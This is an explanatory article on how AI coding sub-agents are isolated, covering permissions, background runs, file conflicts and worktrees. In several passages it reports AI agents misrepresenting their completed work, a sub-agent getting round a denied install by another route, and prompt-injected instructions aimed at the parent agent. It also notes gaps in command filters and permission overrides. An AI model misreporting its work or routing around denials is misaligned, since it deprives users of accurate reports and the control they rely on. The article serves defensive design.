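# Isolation levels for AI sub-agents: synchronous, background, git-worktree and cross-machine execution

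## Sub-agents and what isolation separates

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, to do something such as open a file or run a test. A program around the model, known as the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next request. Before some calls, such as a command that deletes files, the harness stops and shows a permission prompt, which asks a human to approve the action.

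*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. It examines the source code of eleven coding agents and finds that the harness can be very small. The harness of mini-SWE-agent, a research baseline, is about 100 lines long and consists of a loop, a single tool that runs shell commands, a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools, one of which starts further agents.

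A sub-agent is an agent that does one subtask for another agent, called the parent, which starts it and receives the result. Whoever sets up the delegation must decide whether the parent waits for that result and how much the two share while the sub-agent works, which could include files, running programs, passwords, a network connection or a computer. Isolation means keeping such things separate. Most of the evidence about isolation comes from coding agents, which edit and run software on a developer's machine, and it may not fully apply to other agents, such as those that answer email.

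### Why agents delegate

The main reason for using a sub-agent is the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. In a long session it fills up with file contents, tangents and half-finished thoughts, and Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* attributes slower responses and higher costs to this build-up. A sub-agent reads in its own window and returns a summary. For example, a test run may print thousands of lines, but the parent needs only the names of the failing tests and their error messages.

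Another reason to use sub-agents is speed. According to Anthropic, three sub-agents working on unrelated files finish in roughly the time one would take. A user can also give a sub-agent fewer tools or a cheaper model than the parent has. For example, Claude Code includes a sub-agent called Explore for searching code, and the harness gives it no tools for writing or editing files, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. A sub-agent that hasn't seen the conversation in which the parent wrote some code can also review that code without starting from the parent's assumptions.

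The drawback is that every sub-agent has to gather its own background and uses tokens, the word fragments providers count to meter model use. Anthropic suggests delegating tasks that involve exploring ten or more files or that split into three or more independent pieces. It advises against delegating small jobs, chains of dependent steps and parallel edits to the same file. It gives no measurements to support these thresholds, so they are best treated as a vendor's rules of thumb. By default, Claude Code lets up to 20 sub-agents run at once in a session, and sub-agents can start their own, up to three layers below the main conversation.

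A web shop will serve as the running example. A developer asks an agent to overhaul the way the shop handles prices. The agent works in the shop's repository, which holds the project's files together with their recorded history, and it delegates three subtasks:

- (a) find every place in the code that calls the function `calculate_total`;
- (b) rename the field `price` to `unit_price` throughout the orders module;
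- (c) try out an unfamiliar third-party package for currency conversion, together with a database migration, which is a script that changes the structure of the shop's database.

### Timing, conversation and resources

A synchronous sub-agent makes the parent wait until it finishes, while a background sub-agent lets the parent or the user keep working. The two terms describe only timing. In Claude Code, both kinds of sub-agent start in the parent's current working directory unless the user or the parent asks for something different. If a background sub-agent renames `price` while the parent edits the orders module, both are writing to the same files. Moving a sub-agent to the background can therefore remove a protection, because a waiting parent cannot edit anything.

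*Claude Code Pattern 7* (Huang, 2026) reproduces the part of Claude Code that starts sub-agents, which takes `run_in_background` and `isolation` as separate parameters. The harness decides the timing based on whether the parent asked for background execution, the sub-agent's own definition, and several product-wide switches, regardless of the value of `isolation`. It later checks `isolation` separately and, if the value is `worktree`, creates a git worktree, which is an extra working directory with its own files and branch that belongs to the same repository. Synchronous and background sub-agents can therefore each run with or without a worktree. Background sub-agents usually get a shorter list of built-in tools, but this doesn't affect whose files they edit.

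Anthropic describes the ordinary sub-agent as starting with a "fresh, isolated context window". "Isolated" here refers to the conversation, not to whether the two agents share a disk. The sub-agent receives its own instructions, a message from the parent setting out the task and, in most cases, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the repository's state. It does not see the earlier conversation or the files that the parent has already read.

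Claude Code also offers a fork, a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation so far and can work in the parent's directory or in a worktree. A fork in a worktree has the parent's conversation but separate files. Huang shows that, because the inherited messages contain the old file paths, the harness inserts a notice explaining how these correspond to the new ones. Claude Code's experimental agent teams instead have separate conversations and shared files. Several sessions work side by side and exchange messages, but they get no worktrees, and Anthropic tells users to divide the work so that each teammate owns different files.

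A sub-agent and its parent may also share resources, and files are only the most visible of these. A sub-agent may start a web server that occupies a network port the parent needs. It may use the developer's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and access tokens for other systems. In Claude Code, if a sub-agent's definition refers to an outside service that the session already uses, such as GitHub, the sub-agent works through the parent's connection. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls every program's access to memory, disk and network, so two programs on one kernel depend on it to keep them separate.

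Approving one sub-agent's request can also grant permission to other agents, which users may not expect. When a background sub-agent in Claude Code asks for permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the harness applies the grant to the whole session, including the main conversation. According to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, if a user in a worktree session tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, the approval normally also applies in the main checkout (the user's original working directory) and every other worktree of the repository. It remains in effect after the worktree is removed.

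### Where the list of four comes from

Listing the four modes as synchronous, background, worktree and cross-machine makes each look safer than the last. The list matches execution modes that readers of Claude Code's source described in spring 2026, after Anthropic accidentally released the code. *Inside Claude Code* quotes a company spokesperson who called the leak a packaging issue caused by human error, and reports that people had copied the code more than 40,000 times by the time Anthropic took it down.

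Those readers count the modes differently. Huang lists five (synchronous, asynchronous, fork, teammate and remote) and treats worktrees under a separate heading. kahwei-wiki.pages.dev's *Claude Code Architecture Deep Dive* lists three: fork, teammate and worktree. *Claude Code Multi-Agent Internals* (2026) divides the modes into two systems, one for delegating to sub-agents and one for long-lived teammates. Zapvol's *Execution Environment* comes closest to ordering the modes by degree of isolation, from none to a worktree to a remote machine, and it leaves out timing. Its list is more coherent than the four-way version, which mixes two timing settings (synchronous and background) with two isolation settings (worktree and cross-machine), even though a user can combine a timing setting with an isolation setting.

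Anthropic's documentation only partly matches the four isolation levels. It covers both synchronous sub-agents, which it calls "foreground", and background ones. Background is now the default, and in an interactive session on the user's own machine, the parent cannot wait for a sub-agent unless the user changes a setting. Anthropic documents only one value for a sub-agent's `isolation` field, `worktree`. The leaked source also allowed `remote`, which *Isolation & Worktree* on claude-code-inspect.pages.dev marks as available only inside Anthropic. Users outside the company can run whole sessions on another machine or in the cloud and let them exchange messages, which is somewhat different from sending one sub-agent to another machine.

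Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* gives a different list of four ways to run agents: sub-agents, a screen for managing separate background sessions, agent teams, and scripts that run many sub-agents. It describes worktrees as a supporting tool instead.

The four modes are one product's options rather than an industry standard. It is unclear how much the industry agrees on isolation. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares 13 open-source coding agents and lists execution isolation among the features on which designs converge, because external constraints dominate there. The sample excluded Claude Code, since Anthropic had not published its source. Barbaste and colleagues, who included the commercial products, found that harnesses vary widely in how they control what runs. Mini-SWE-agent has limits on cost and steps and little else, while OpenAI's Codex CLI combines policy rules,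 a second model that reviews requests, and operating-system restrictions on three platforms. Aider, which is in both samples, never starts a sub-agent, so there is no question of whether the parent should wait.

### What stays shared

The table below shows what a parent and its sub-agent still share under each arrangement. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network on the host's kernel, and a virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The first three rows describe an ordinary setup with no further restrictions. The last two depend a lot on configuration, so they show the usual case.

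| Arrangement | Working files | Git history and branches | Running processes | Credentials | Network | Kernel | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared directory, synchronous | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Shared directory, background | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Git worktree | Separate copy | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
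| Container or virtual machine | Only folders the user lets in | Only if the user lets the repository in | Separate | Only those the user passes in | Own view; reach depends on the rules | Container: shared. Virtual machine: separate | Shared |
| Remote session | Separate copy | Separate copy; both may push to one server | Separate | Only those the user sends | The other machine's | Separate | Separate |

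The first two rows are identical because running a sub-agent in the background changes its timing, not its isolation. The third row differs from them in one column. Anthropic claims only that worktrees "isolate file edits", and "separate copy" in the table means only that the sub-agent has its own set of project files. A program that runs in a worktree can still open whatever the developer's account can open, including keys in the home directory. The Claude Code harness adds checks that block edits to the main checkout, but git has no such checks.

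Separate files also don't remove dependencies between tasks. Lecture slides from UT Austin include the code comment "Isolation does not fix task coupling." If the parent writes a new invoice page that reads `price` while a sub-agent in a worktree renames the field to `unit_price`, each copy may run correctly until someone merges them.

Zapvol labels remote execution (the bottom row) "fully isolated", which is about right for the local disk and local processes. But running a sub-agent remotely does not limit what it can do with its credentials. A remote sub-agent with a token for the shop's live database can delete the customer table as easily as a local one can.

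The three web-shop subtasks fall in different parts of the table. Searching for callers of `calculate_total` changes nothing on disk, so sharing the directory does little harm, and delegating the search keeps the parent's conversation shorter. The rename mostly concerns the first column, because two agents could edit the same files at once. The package trial involves nearly every column. Installing a package can run a stranger's code under the developer's account, with access to the developer's keys and network, and the migration alters a database outside the repository. A worktree would give the sub-agent its own copy of the migration script, but running that copy would still change the shared database.

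## Synchronous sub-agents in a shared workspace

The simplest way to delegate is to start a sub-agent in the parent's own directory and wait for it to finish. Mistral Vibe, Mistral AI's coding agent, always makes the parent wait. Claude Code runs sub-agents in the background by default, but the main agent can wait in scripted runs, and a sub-agent that starts its own sub-agents normally waits for their reports.

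### One delegation, step by step

Suppose the web-shop agent delegates subtask (a), the search for every call to `calculate_total`. In Claude Code, a synchronous delegation works like this:

1. The parent writes a call to a tool named Agent. The call names a type of sub-agent, here Explore, and includes a brief, which is the message that sets out the task.
2. The harness starts a new conversation with the brief in it. The parent pauses, as it would during a slow test run.
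3. The sub-agent runs its own loop. It searches for the function's name, opens the files that contain it and searches again. None of these calls or their results enter the parent's context window.
4. If a call needs approval, the harness shows the user a permission prompt. An ordinary sub-agent can't ask the user anything else, because Claude Code removes the tool for asking questions.
5. The sub-agent writes a final message. The harness gives it to the parent as the result of the Agent call, and the parent continues.

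Claude Code also scans the sub-agent's final message before the parent reads it. The sub-agent may have opened a file or web page containing instructions aimed at the parent, so the scan flags text that imitates the harness's own messages or mentions settings that turn off permission prompts. Claude Code adds a header stating that any claim of approval in the report does not count as the user's approval. According to Anthropic, the scan never removes text or judges whether it is malicious. It also doesn't check whether the report is true.

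### What the parent puts in the brief

A sub-agent that starts with a fresh conversation depends heavily on its brief. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured how often necessary details are left out, using a system in which one agent delegates coding to another through two free-text fields, `task` and `context`. Each call starts a new conversation, but the files from earlier calls remain. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the parent had a necessary detail and never included it in any call. These omissions were concentrated in compliance review, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others scored 0.44. The true rate is probably higher, because a detail that arrived after the sub-agent had written the code was counted as the sub-agent's error. The gap in scores is harder to interpret, since difficult tasks may have more details to omit.

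A parent agent can also write a guess into its brief as an instruction. In one test from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a company had moved its logs to a new server cluster after its supplier stopped accepting them at the old one. The supplier then reported that the new cluster was losing some data, and an engineer asked an agent to fix this through a sub-agent. A parent running on MiniMax-M2.7 instructed the sub-agent to switch back to the old address. The sub-agent did so and confirmed that address as live, although it no longer worked. A parent running on MiniMax-M3 wrote in its brief that the supplier had retired the old cluster and that no alternative was documented, and instructed the sub-agent to keep the arrangement that lost the least data.

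*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) recommends that a brief state the exact question, the sources and tools the sub-agent may use, the answer format, the success criteria, and when to stop and report uncertainty. For subtask (a), the brief could ask for the file and line number of every call, including those in tests and page templates, plus a separate list of places where the code builds a function name at runtime, since a text search would miss those.

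*LCM* (2026) describes a system for managing long contexts in which a sub-agent that delegates further must state both the work it is handing off and the work it is keeping. This requirement is meant to prevent an endless chain of agents passing on the same task.

### Fresh and copied context

Instead of relying on a careful brief, a tool can copy the parent's conversation to the sub-agent, as Claude Code does in a fork. A fork costs less than a fresh sub-agent that needs the same background, because the model provider can reuse its stored processing of the shared text. Codex CLI can also copy only the last few turns, and it leaves out intermediate tool calls and reasoning, according to Barbaste and colleagues.

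Copying the conversation also copies conclusions the parent has since abandoned. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tests how much this matters, using small open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Every sub-agent received enough evidence to solve a counting or adding task. Some received nothing else, some also received the parent's correct conclusion, and others received both the correct conclusion and up to 32 copies of an outdated one.

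With 32 outdated copies, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 66% to about 47%. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models mostly ignored the outdated conclusion and scored 13 to 15 percentage points higher than with the evidence alone. Average accuracy across four models was 71.5% with a fresh start, 73.7% with everything copied and 94.8% with only the correct conclusion added. The 94.8% is an upper limit, because the researchers already knew which conclusion was correct. On two established question-answering datasets, selecting what to copy beat copying everything by smaller margins of 7 and 10 points.

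The models in commercial coding agents are much more capable than these, so they may handle a corrected mistake well. The results were more worrying when the researchers removed the correct conclusion and left only the outdated one. Every model they tested this way followed the outdated conclusion between 69% and 97% of the time, even though the evidence supported a different one. If the web-shop parent wrongly concluded early on that only the orders module calls `calculate_total`, and never noticed the mistake, a fork would inherit the error without a correction.

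For this reason, a fork is a poor choice for checking the parent's work. Soldani warns that Claude Code may start one on its own when a user asks for a review, and suggests naming a specific reviewer with an @-mention. Even a reviewer with a fresh context is only partly independent, since it usually reads the same project instructions and runs on the same model as the parent.

### Inherited directories, credentials and permissions

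A Claude Code sub-agent inherits the rules in the user's settings, as well as the directory and the developer's credentials. For example, a rule that forbids `git push` applies to both the sub-agent and the parent. If the sub-agent changes directory in one shell command, the change does not carry over to its next command or affect the parent.

A permission mode determines what happens when a tool call would normally need approval. In manual mode Claude Code asks the user, in accept-edits mode it allows file edits automatically, and in auto mode a second model reviews the call. Bypass mode skips the prompts, and plan mode allows only read-only exploration. A sub-agent's definition can specify its own mode, but Claude Code ignores that choice when the main conversation is in accept-edits, auto or bypass mode.

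A reviewer that the user has put in plan mode can therefore have its edits approved automatically. Soldani points out that this is the ordinary case, because interactive terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode unless the user or an organisation changes the setting. The override can also make a sub-agent stricter, since a parent in plan mode keeps its sub-agents in plan mode. If the parent is in manual mode, the sub-agent's own setting usually applies, and it can be more permissive than the parent's. The sub-agent can't switch itself to bypass mode.

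Other harnesses handle inheritance differently. The table below is based on Barbaste and colleagues' reading of the source code in July 2026, except for the Claude Code row, which comes from Anthropic's later documentation.

| Harness | Conversation at the start | Tools and permissions | Several sub-agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fresh, or a full copy | The sub-agent's own tool list, or most of the parent's tools; a permissive parent mode overrides the sub-agent's mode | Yes |
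| Codex CLI | Fresh, the last few turns, or a full copy | Inherits the parent's command policy and operating-system restrictions | Yes |
| Mistral Vibe | Fresh | Only the `explore` profile may run as a sub-agent; it inherits stored permissions | No |
| Hermes | Fresh | Only tools the parent also has, minus six | Yes, three by default |
| OpenCode | New session | Inherits what the parent may not do | Yes |
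| OpenHands | Fresh | Set in the sub-agent's definition | Yes |

Mistral Vibe is the most restrictive. Its parent can start one search sub-agent at a time, and that sub-agent can't start another.

Hermes, the harness from Nous Research, gives a sub-agent only the tools that appear in both its own configuration and the parent's. According to a comment in the code, a "subagent must not gain tools the parent lacks". Hermes also blocks six tools, so sub-agents can't contact the user, write to long-term memory, schedule work or, by default, delegate further. Claude Code doesn't limit sub-agents to the parent's tools, and a sub-agent's definition can connect it to an outside service that the main conversation can't use.

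OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, passes the parent's denials to its sub-agents but not its approvals. If the web-shop parent may not edit the payments folder, neither may its sub-agent. This is safer than letting the parent's permissive mode override a sub-agent's stricter rules, but it only helps if someone has denied the dangerous action to the parent, and OpenCode allows most actions inside the project by default.

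### Restricting tools instead of separating files

A sub-agent that can't write doesn't need its own copy of the files. If the user gives it only the Claude Code tools Read, Grep and Glob, it can open files, search their contents and find them by name, but it can't change them. Soldani considers this restriction stronger than plan mode because it works whatever mode the parent is in. It suits subtask (a), which needs only those three tools.

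The protection is much weaker if the sub-agent also has a shell, because a command such as `sed -i`, or any script the sub-agent runs, can rewrite a file. Anthropic describes an example sub-agent with Read, Grep, Glob and Bash as unable to edit or write files. It has no dedicated editing tools, but it can still change files through Bash.

Users can block dangerous commands with a hook, a script that the harness runs before each command. Anthropic gives the example of a database sub-agent whose hook rejects SQL keywords such as `DELETE` and `UPDATE`. The shorter of Anthropic's two versions of this hook omits `REPLACE` and `MERGE`, which can also change data. Soldani similarly notes that a filter for `rm -rf` misses the equivalent `rm -fr`. In Claude Code, a hook that crashes or times out normally lets the command through, unless the user has configured failures to block it. Operating-system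 limits on writing are more reliable because they don't depend on recognising every harmful command.

Small configuration choices can also undo a restriction:

- Turning on a sub-agent's persistent memory automatically enables the Write and Edit tools.
- Claude Code ignores misspelled field names without reporting an error, so a list of forbidden tools under `disallowedtools` instead of `disallowedTools` has no effect.
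- A sub-agent that keeps the Agent tool can pass the task to another sub-agent with more tools than it has.

### Working on the live files

A sub-agent that shares the developer's directory sees the project as it is now. Suppose the developer has written a discount page that calls `calculate_total` but hasn't committed it yet. A sub-agent searching the shared directory will find that call, but one in a Claude Code worktree would miss it by default, because the worktree starts from the repository's default branch.

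The parent also has nothing to merge afterwards. It receives a list of files and line numbers that match its own files, and it can check the list with a search that prints only the number of matches. If a permission prompt appears, the user is more likely to know what it concerns, because only one task is running. This advantage mostly disappears in auto mode, where a second model makes many of these decisions.

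The same directness is a problem when the sub-agent edits files. If the developer delegates the rename from `price` to `unit_price`, a running copy of the shop could break when the sub-agent has changed only half the module. A server error might also stop the sub-agent partway. Claude Code then returns any text the sub-agent had written, or just an error message if it had only made tool calls, and the finished edits remain in the directory. The developer can inspect them with `git diff`, but the output will also include any earlier uncommitted work. Committing that work first makes the sub-agent's changes much easier to identify and undo.

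A subtler failure is a summary that misdescribes the work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) studied failures reported by users and found that an agent misrepresented what it had done in 10.3% of cases. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. Because the cases come from complaints, they don't show how often agents misreport in general. They also concern reports to people, but a parent agent that reads only a sub-agent's summary is in a similar position.

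Real test results don't rule this out. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong branch, so the changes never reached the pull request that the developer was waiting to review. Claude Code keeps each sub-agent's full transcript for 30 days by default, but the parent receives only the final report. The parent can reopen most sub-agents to ask a follow-up question, but not Explore, so an unclear answer to subtask (a) may mean repeating the search.

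Synchronous execution also leaves the parent idle while the sub-agent runs. In Claude Code, the user can press Ctrl+B to move the task to the background.

Several sub-agents can work at once while the parent waits, because the parent can issue multiple delegation calls in one message and then wait for all the results. OpenCode runs such calls in parallel, and *LCM* describes a tool for parallel delegation that takes a list of tasks and starts a sub-agent for each. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, runs the calls one after another within a turn. When sub-agents run in parallel, two that are renaming fields in the orders module could overwrite each other's edits.

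## Background sub-agents that run while the parent continues

A synchronous sub-agent returns its result as the response to the call that started it. That doesn't work for a background sub-agent, because the parent continues before the sub-agent finishes. The harness has to track the task, deliver the result later and give the user and the parent a way to stop the task.

### From the start to the completion notice

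Suppose the web-shop developer delegates subtask (b), renaming `price` to `unit_price` in the orders module, and carries on building an invoice page with the parent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code handles the delegation like this:

1. The parent calls the Agent tool. The harness starts the sub-agent as a separate task and gives the parent an ID for it.
2. The sub-agent runs its own loop, and the harness saves its transcript to a file. The developer can type `/tasks` to see what is running.
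3. The parent keeps working. If the developer asks how the rename is going, the parent can report only that it is still running.
4. The parent can send a correction partway through, such as an instruction to leave the tests alone. The sub-agent treats this as normal direction, but no message from another agent can approve a pending permission prompt.
5. When the sub-agent finishes, the harness delivers its report in a completion notification, which the parent reads in a later turn. The harness marks the notification as an automated event so that the parent doesn't mistake it for a message from the user.

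Barbaste and colleagues found that other harnesses deliver late results differently. Hermes waits and adds the result as a new turn. This leaves the earlier conversation unchanged, so the model provider can reuse its cached processing. OpenCode inserts the result as an artificial user message, which seems riskier because the parent could treat malicious instructions in the result as the user's own.

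If a server error ends a background sub-agent's run, Claude Code marks it as failed and sends the parent the error with the sub-agent's last output.

### Stopping a background sub-agent

In the Claude Code source that Barbaste and colleagues examined, aborting the parent also aborts its sub-agents, but aborting a sub-agent leaves the parent running. The developer can therefore stop the rename without losing the conversation about the invoice page. If the developer exits the session, Claude Code warns that running sub-agents will stop and offers to move the whole session to the background.

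Whether the parent can restart a stopped sub-agent depends on who stopped it. If the parent did, it can restart the sub-agent by sending it a message. If the user did, Anthropic's documentation says the harness rejects the parent's message and tells the parent that the agent was cancelled. Without this rule, a parent could undo the user's decision by following up on the task.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo its edits, and programs it started may keep running. Anthropic notes that a shell command started by a synchronous sub-agent stops when that sub-agent's run ends, but one started by a background sub-agent can continue after the sub-agent's final response. In a local interactive session, such commands have no time limit. If the sub-agent started a test server to check the rename, the server could still occupy its network port an hour later.

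### Detached background sessions

A background sub-agent belongs to the session that started it. Claude Code also offers background sessions, which are full conversations that run without an open terminal. A user starts one with `claude --bg` or from agent view, the screen that lists them. Each background session has its own process, and a background service called the supervisor keeps it running.

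| | Background sub-agent | Detached background session |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the result | The parent agent | The user |
| What happens when the user closes the terminal | It stops, unless the user has moved its session to the background | It keeps running |
| Where permission prompts appear | In the main session | In the detached session, which agent view lists under "Needs input" |
| Which files it edits by default | Those in the parent's directory | Those in its own worktree |

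According to Anthropic, the supervisor restarts a background session that exits unexpectedly. After about an hour without a user attached, it stops a session that has finished or is waiting for a new message. The conversation stays on disk, so a reply restarts the session. Sessions survive the computer going to sleep. Shutting the computer down stops them, although the user can usually resume from the saved conversation.

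A detached session has no parent agent to check its work, so the user must check it. Agent view shows a one-line summary of what each session is doing, written by a small model. Sub-agents that the session has started don't get their own lines, so the user has to open the session or read the transcripts to find out what they did.

Moving a running session to the background can also cause a command to run twice. If a shell command is still running and the user doesn't wait for it, Claude Code stops it, and the conversation has no record that it started. The agent may then run it again. Rerunning a search is harmless, but subtask (c) includes a database migration. If Claude Code interrupts the migration after it has changed half the tables, a second run might fail or change some of the data twice.

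### Permission prompts when nobody is watching

A developer who is busy with the invoice page may not notice that the background sub-agent doing the rename has stopped to ask for permission. The harness can deny the request, let a model decide, or wait for the user.

Claude Code used to refuse any action by a background sub-agent that would have needed a prompt, while a synchronous sub-agent could still ask, as shown in the older source that Barbaste and colleagues describe in their July 2026 study. OpenCode similarly rejects every approval request when it runs without a user interface.

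Automatic denial ensures that no action requiring a human's approval happens without it. But the sub-agent may be unable to finish its task, or it may try another way to do what was denied. For example, if the harness refuses to let it install the currency package in subtask (c), it might download the package's code with a command that the rules allow. The user may never learn about the refusal if the final report leaves it out.

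The current version of Claude Code waits for the user instead. Anthropic says the prompt appears in the main session with the name of the sub-agent that needs permission. The user can approve the call or press Esc to deny it, and denying it doesn't stop the sub-agent. Permission prompts never expire, so a request that arrives after the developer leaves for the evening holds up the work until morning.

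Detached sessions also wait for the user to answer. A user can answer an ordinary question from agent view, but Anthropic requires them to open the session to answer a permission prompt. This is slower, but it shows the user the conversation that led to the request. A prompt in the main session comes with less context, because the user has been following different work. If several sub-agents send requests at once, users may start approving ones they don't understand.

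In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews each sub-agent's tool calls using the main conversation's rules. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier also reviews its work and report before the parent receives them.

Codex CLI has a similar reviewer called Guardian. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Guardian examines the exact action the agent plans to take, and the harness treats a timeout or a malformed answer as a refusal. Hermes has an optional reviewer that can approve, deny or escalate.

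A classifier lets work continue overnight, and it can catch some dangerous commands that a tired user would approve. But nobody sees its mistakes as they happen. If it wrongly approves a command that deletes customer records, the user will probably find out from the damage or the transcript.

Claude Code also lets some detached sessions commit their work without asking. After a session changes code in a worktree it entered, the harness instructs the agent to commit the changes and, if the repository has a remote server, push the branch. The instructions forbid merging, force-pushing and pushing to the main branch, and the user's own git instructions take priority. An agent that edits the user's original files still asks before committing. The reason seems to be that a commit on a separate branch is easy to discard, although pushing it sends the code to another machine.

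### A lost update, line by line

Permissions don't prevent two agents from interfering with each other, because each agent's edit may be perfectly acceptable on its own. Consider this function in the orders module:

```python
def line_total(item):
    amount = item.price * item.quantity
    return amount
```

The background sub-agent needs to rename `price` on the second line. The parent, working on invoices, wants to round the result on the third. Suppose that each agent reads the file, changes its own copy and writes the whole file back:

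| Step | Second line on disk | Third line on disk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The parent reads the file | `amount = item.price * item.quantity` | `return amount` |
| 2. The sub-agent reads the file | `amount = item.price * item.quantity` | `return amount` |
| 3. The sub-agent writes its version | `amount = item.unit_price * item.quantity` | `return amount` |
| 4. The parent writes its version | `amount = item.price * item.quantity` | `return round(amount, 2)` |

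The parent's copy dates from before the rename, so writing it back restores `item.price`. Programmers call this a lost update. Neither agent receives an error, and the sub-agent's report that it had renamed every use was true at the time. `git diff` shows only the rounding change, because neither agent committed anything and the command compares the final file with the last commit. The developer may not notice until an order fails because `item.price` no longer exists.

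Replacing only the text that needs to change avoids this particular loss. Claude Code's Edit tool takes an exact piece of old text and its replacement. In step 4, the parent would use it to replace `return amount` with `return round(amount, 2)`, and the renamed line would stay unchanged. Mistral Vibe's file-writing tool can only create new files, which makes whole-file overwrites harder.

### A stale read

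An agent can also be misled by files it never edits. Suppose the field is defined in `models.py` and used in `invoice.py`:

1. The sub-agent renames the field in `models.py`.
2. The parent runs the tests before the sub-agent has reached `invoice.py`.
3. The tests load the new `models.py` and the old `invoice.py`, and they fail because the item has no field called `price`.
4. The sub-agent updates `invoice.py`, and the two files agree again.
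5. The parent responds to the failed test by adding `price` back to `models.py`.

The parent has fixed a fault that no longer exists, and the shop now has two names for one field. The parent could also make the opposite mistake by running the tests just before the sub-agent starts editing, then reporting that everything passes even though the code has since changed. The risk is milder for the search in subtask (a), where the parent's edits could shift the line numbers while the sub-agent is collecting them.

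### What a changed-file check catches

Some harnesses check whether a file has changed since the agent last read it. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* describes an older version of Claude Code that checked twice. The first check ran before the permission prompt, so the user didn't waste time reviewing an edit that would fail. The second ran after the user approved the edit, immediately before the tool wrote to disk. A code comment warned developers not to let any other operation run between the second check and the write.

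For this to work between agents, each one needs its own record of what it has read. Barbaste and colleagues found that Claude Code copies this record when it starts a sub-agent. If the parent and sub-agent shared one record, the sub-agent's latest read could make the parent's outdated view look current.

Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code refused any edit to a file that had changed since the agent read it. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. The edit now goes ahead if the old text still matches the file exactly and unambiguously, and the result includes a note that the file contains other changes. The table shows how the current rule handles different cases:

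| Situation | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|
| The parent tries to replace text that the sub-agent has already changed | Yes. The old text no longer matches, so the parent must read the file again |
| The parent edits a different line in the same file | It allows the edit, keeps both changes and adds a note |
| A shell command overwrites the whole file | No. The command doesn't use the Edit tool |
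| The parent runs tests on half-finished edits | No. Running tests doesn't call the Edit tool |
| The parent creates a page that uses the old field name | No. The check doesn't compare the new page with other files |

The relaxed rule prevents many unnecessary refusals, but it lets through edits that conflict in meaning. Suppose the sub-agent adds sales tax to the second line of `line_total` while the parent adds it to the third. Both pieces of old text still match, so both edits succeed and customers pay tax twice. The older rule would have made the second agent reread the file before editing. Under the current rule, the agent learns about the other changes from a note it receives only after its own edit has gone through, and it has to act on that note.

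Exact matching matters here because a failed match is a sign that something has changed. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode, Gemini CLI and Hermes also accept approximate matches, which help when a model copies the old text slightly wrong. But approximate matching could also treat `item.unit_price` as a small copying error and replace it with the parent's older version. After three failed edits, Hermes rewrites the whole file, which could turn a detected conflict into a lost update unless the agent rereads the file first.

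### Keeping agents out of the same files

The simplest remedy is to assign each agent its own files. Claude Code's agent teams, which are off by default (Anthropic, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*), rely on this because teammates don't get separate worktrees. One teammate might own the orders module while another owns the invoice pages. But the assignment is only an instruction, and it is hard to follow when a task involves both areas. For example, a renamed field may appear in both, or both teammates may need to edit the project's list of packages.

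Agent teams can also override worktree isolation that the user has configured. According to Anthropic, if teams are on and the parent names a new sub-agent, an interactive session normally launches it as a teammate. The teammate works in the main session's directory even if the sub-agent's definition specifies a worktree. The parent can name a sub-agent without asking the user. To keep the worktree, the parent must request isolation in the call itself.

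Locks are another way to prevent conflicting edits, but Claude Code uses them for other purposes. According to alexop.dev, agent teams use file locking to stop two teammates from claiming the same task. Two teammates with different tasks can still edit the same source file. Claude Code also locks a worktree while an agent is using it, but Anthropic describes this as protection against another process deleting the worktree during clean-up.

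A lock on the source files themselves would prevent the lost update above if the parent had to acquire it before reading and hold it until after writing. But an agent may take many minutes between reading and writing, and anything else that needed the files would have to wait. Shell commands would also need to respect the lock. Preventing the stale test run would require locking every file the tests load, which in practice could mean running the agents one at a time.

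For detached sessions, Claude Code uses separate files instead. A session starts in the user's directory and can read everything there. Before editing, it must move to its own git worktree, and until it does, the harness refuses its calls to the Edit, Write and NotebookEdit tools on the shared files. Anthropic lists several exceptions:

- A session that the user moved to the background partway through keeps editing the files it was already editing.
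- A session that is already in a separate worktree stays there.
- A project outside git gets no worktree unless the user has configured a replacement, so parallel sessions can overwrite each other's work.
- The rule doesn't cover files outside the working directory.

A developer could easily overlook the first exception, send a half-finished conversation to the background and start a new one in the same directory, leaving two agents editing the same files. The checks also don't track what shell commands write. Anthropic gives the example of `cp`, which can still overwrite a file in the main checkout.

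Users can turn the rule off by setting `worktree.bgIsolation` to `"none"` in the project's settings, which lets background sessions edit the main checkout directly. Anthropic suggests this for repositories where worktrees are impractical. Some users may also do it because they have turned on `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which removes the tool a session needs to enter a worktree and so leaves it unable to edit the project's files. Starting the session with `claude --bg --worktree` avoids this problem and keeps the session in its own worktree.

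A detached session that runs a rename gets its own files automatically, but an ordinary background sub-agent given the same task shares its parent's directory unless someone requests a worktree. A detached session's own sub-agents work in that session's worktree by default, so they can still overwrite each other's edits.

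## Git worktrees as separate copies of the files

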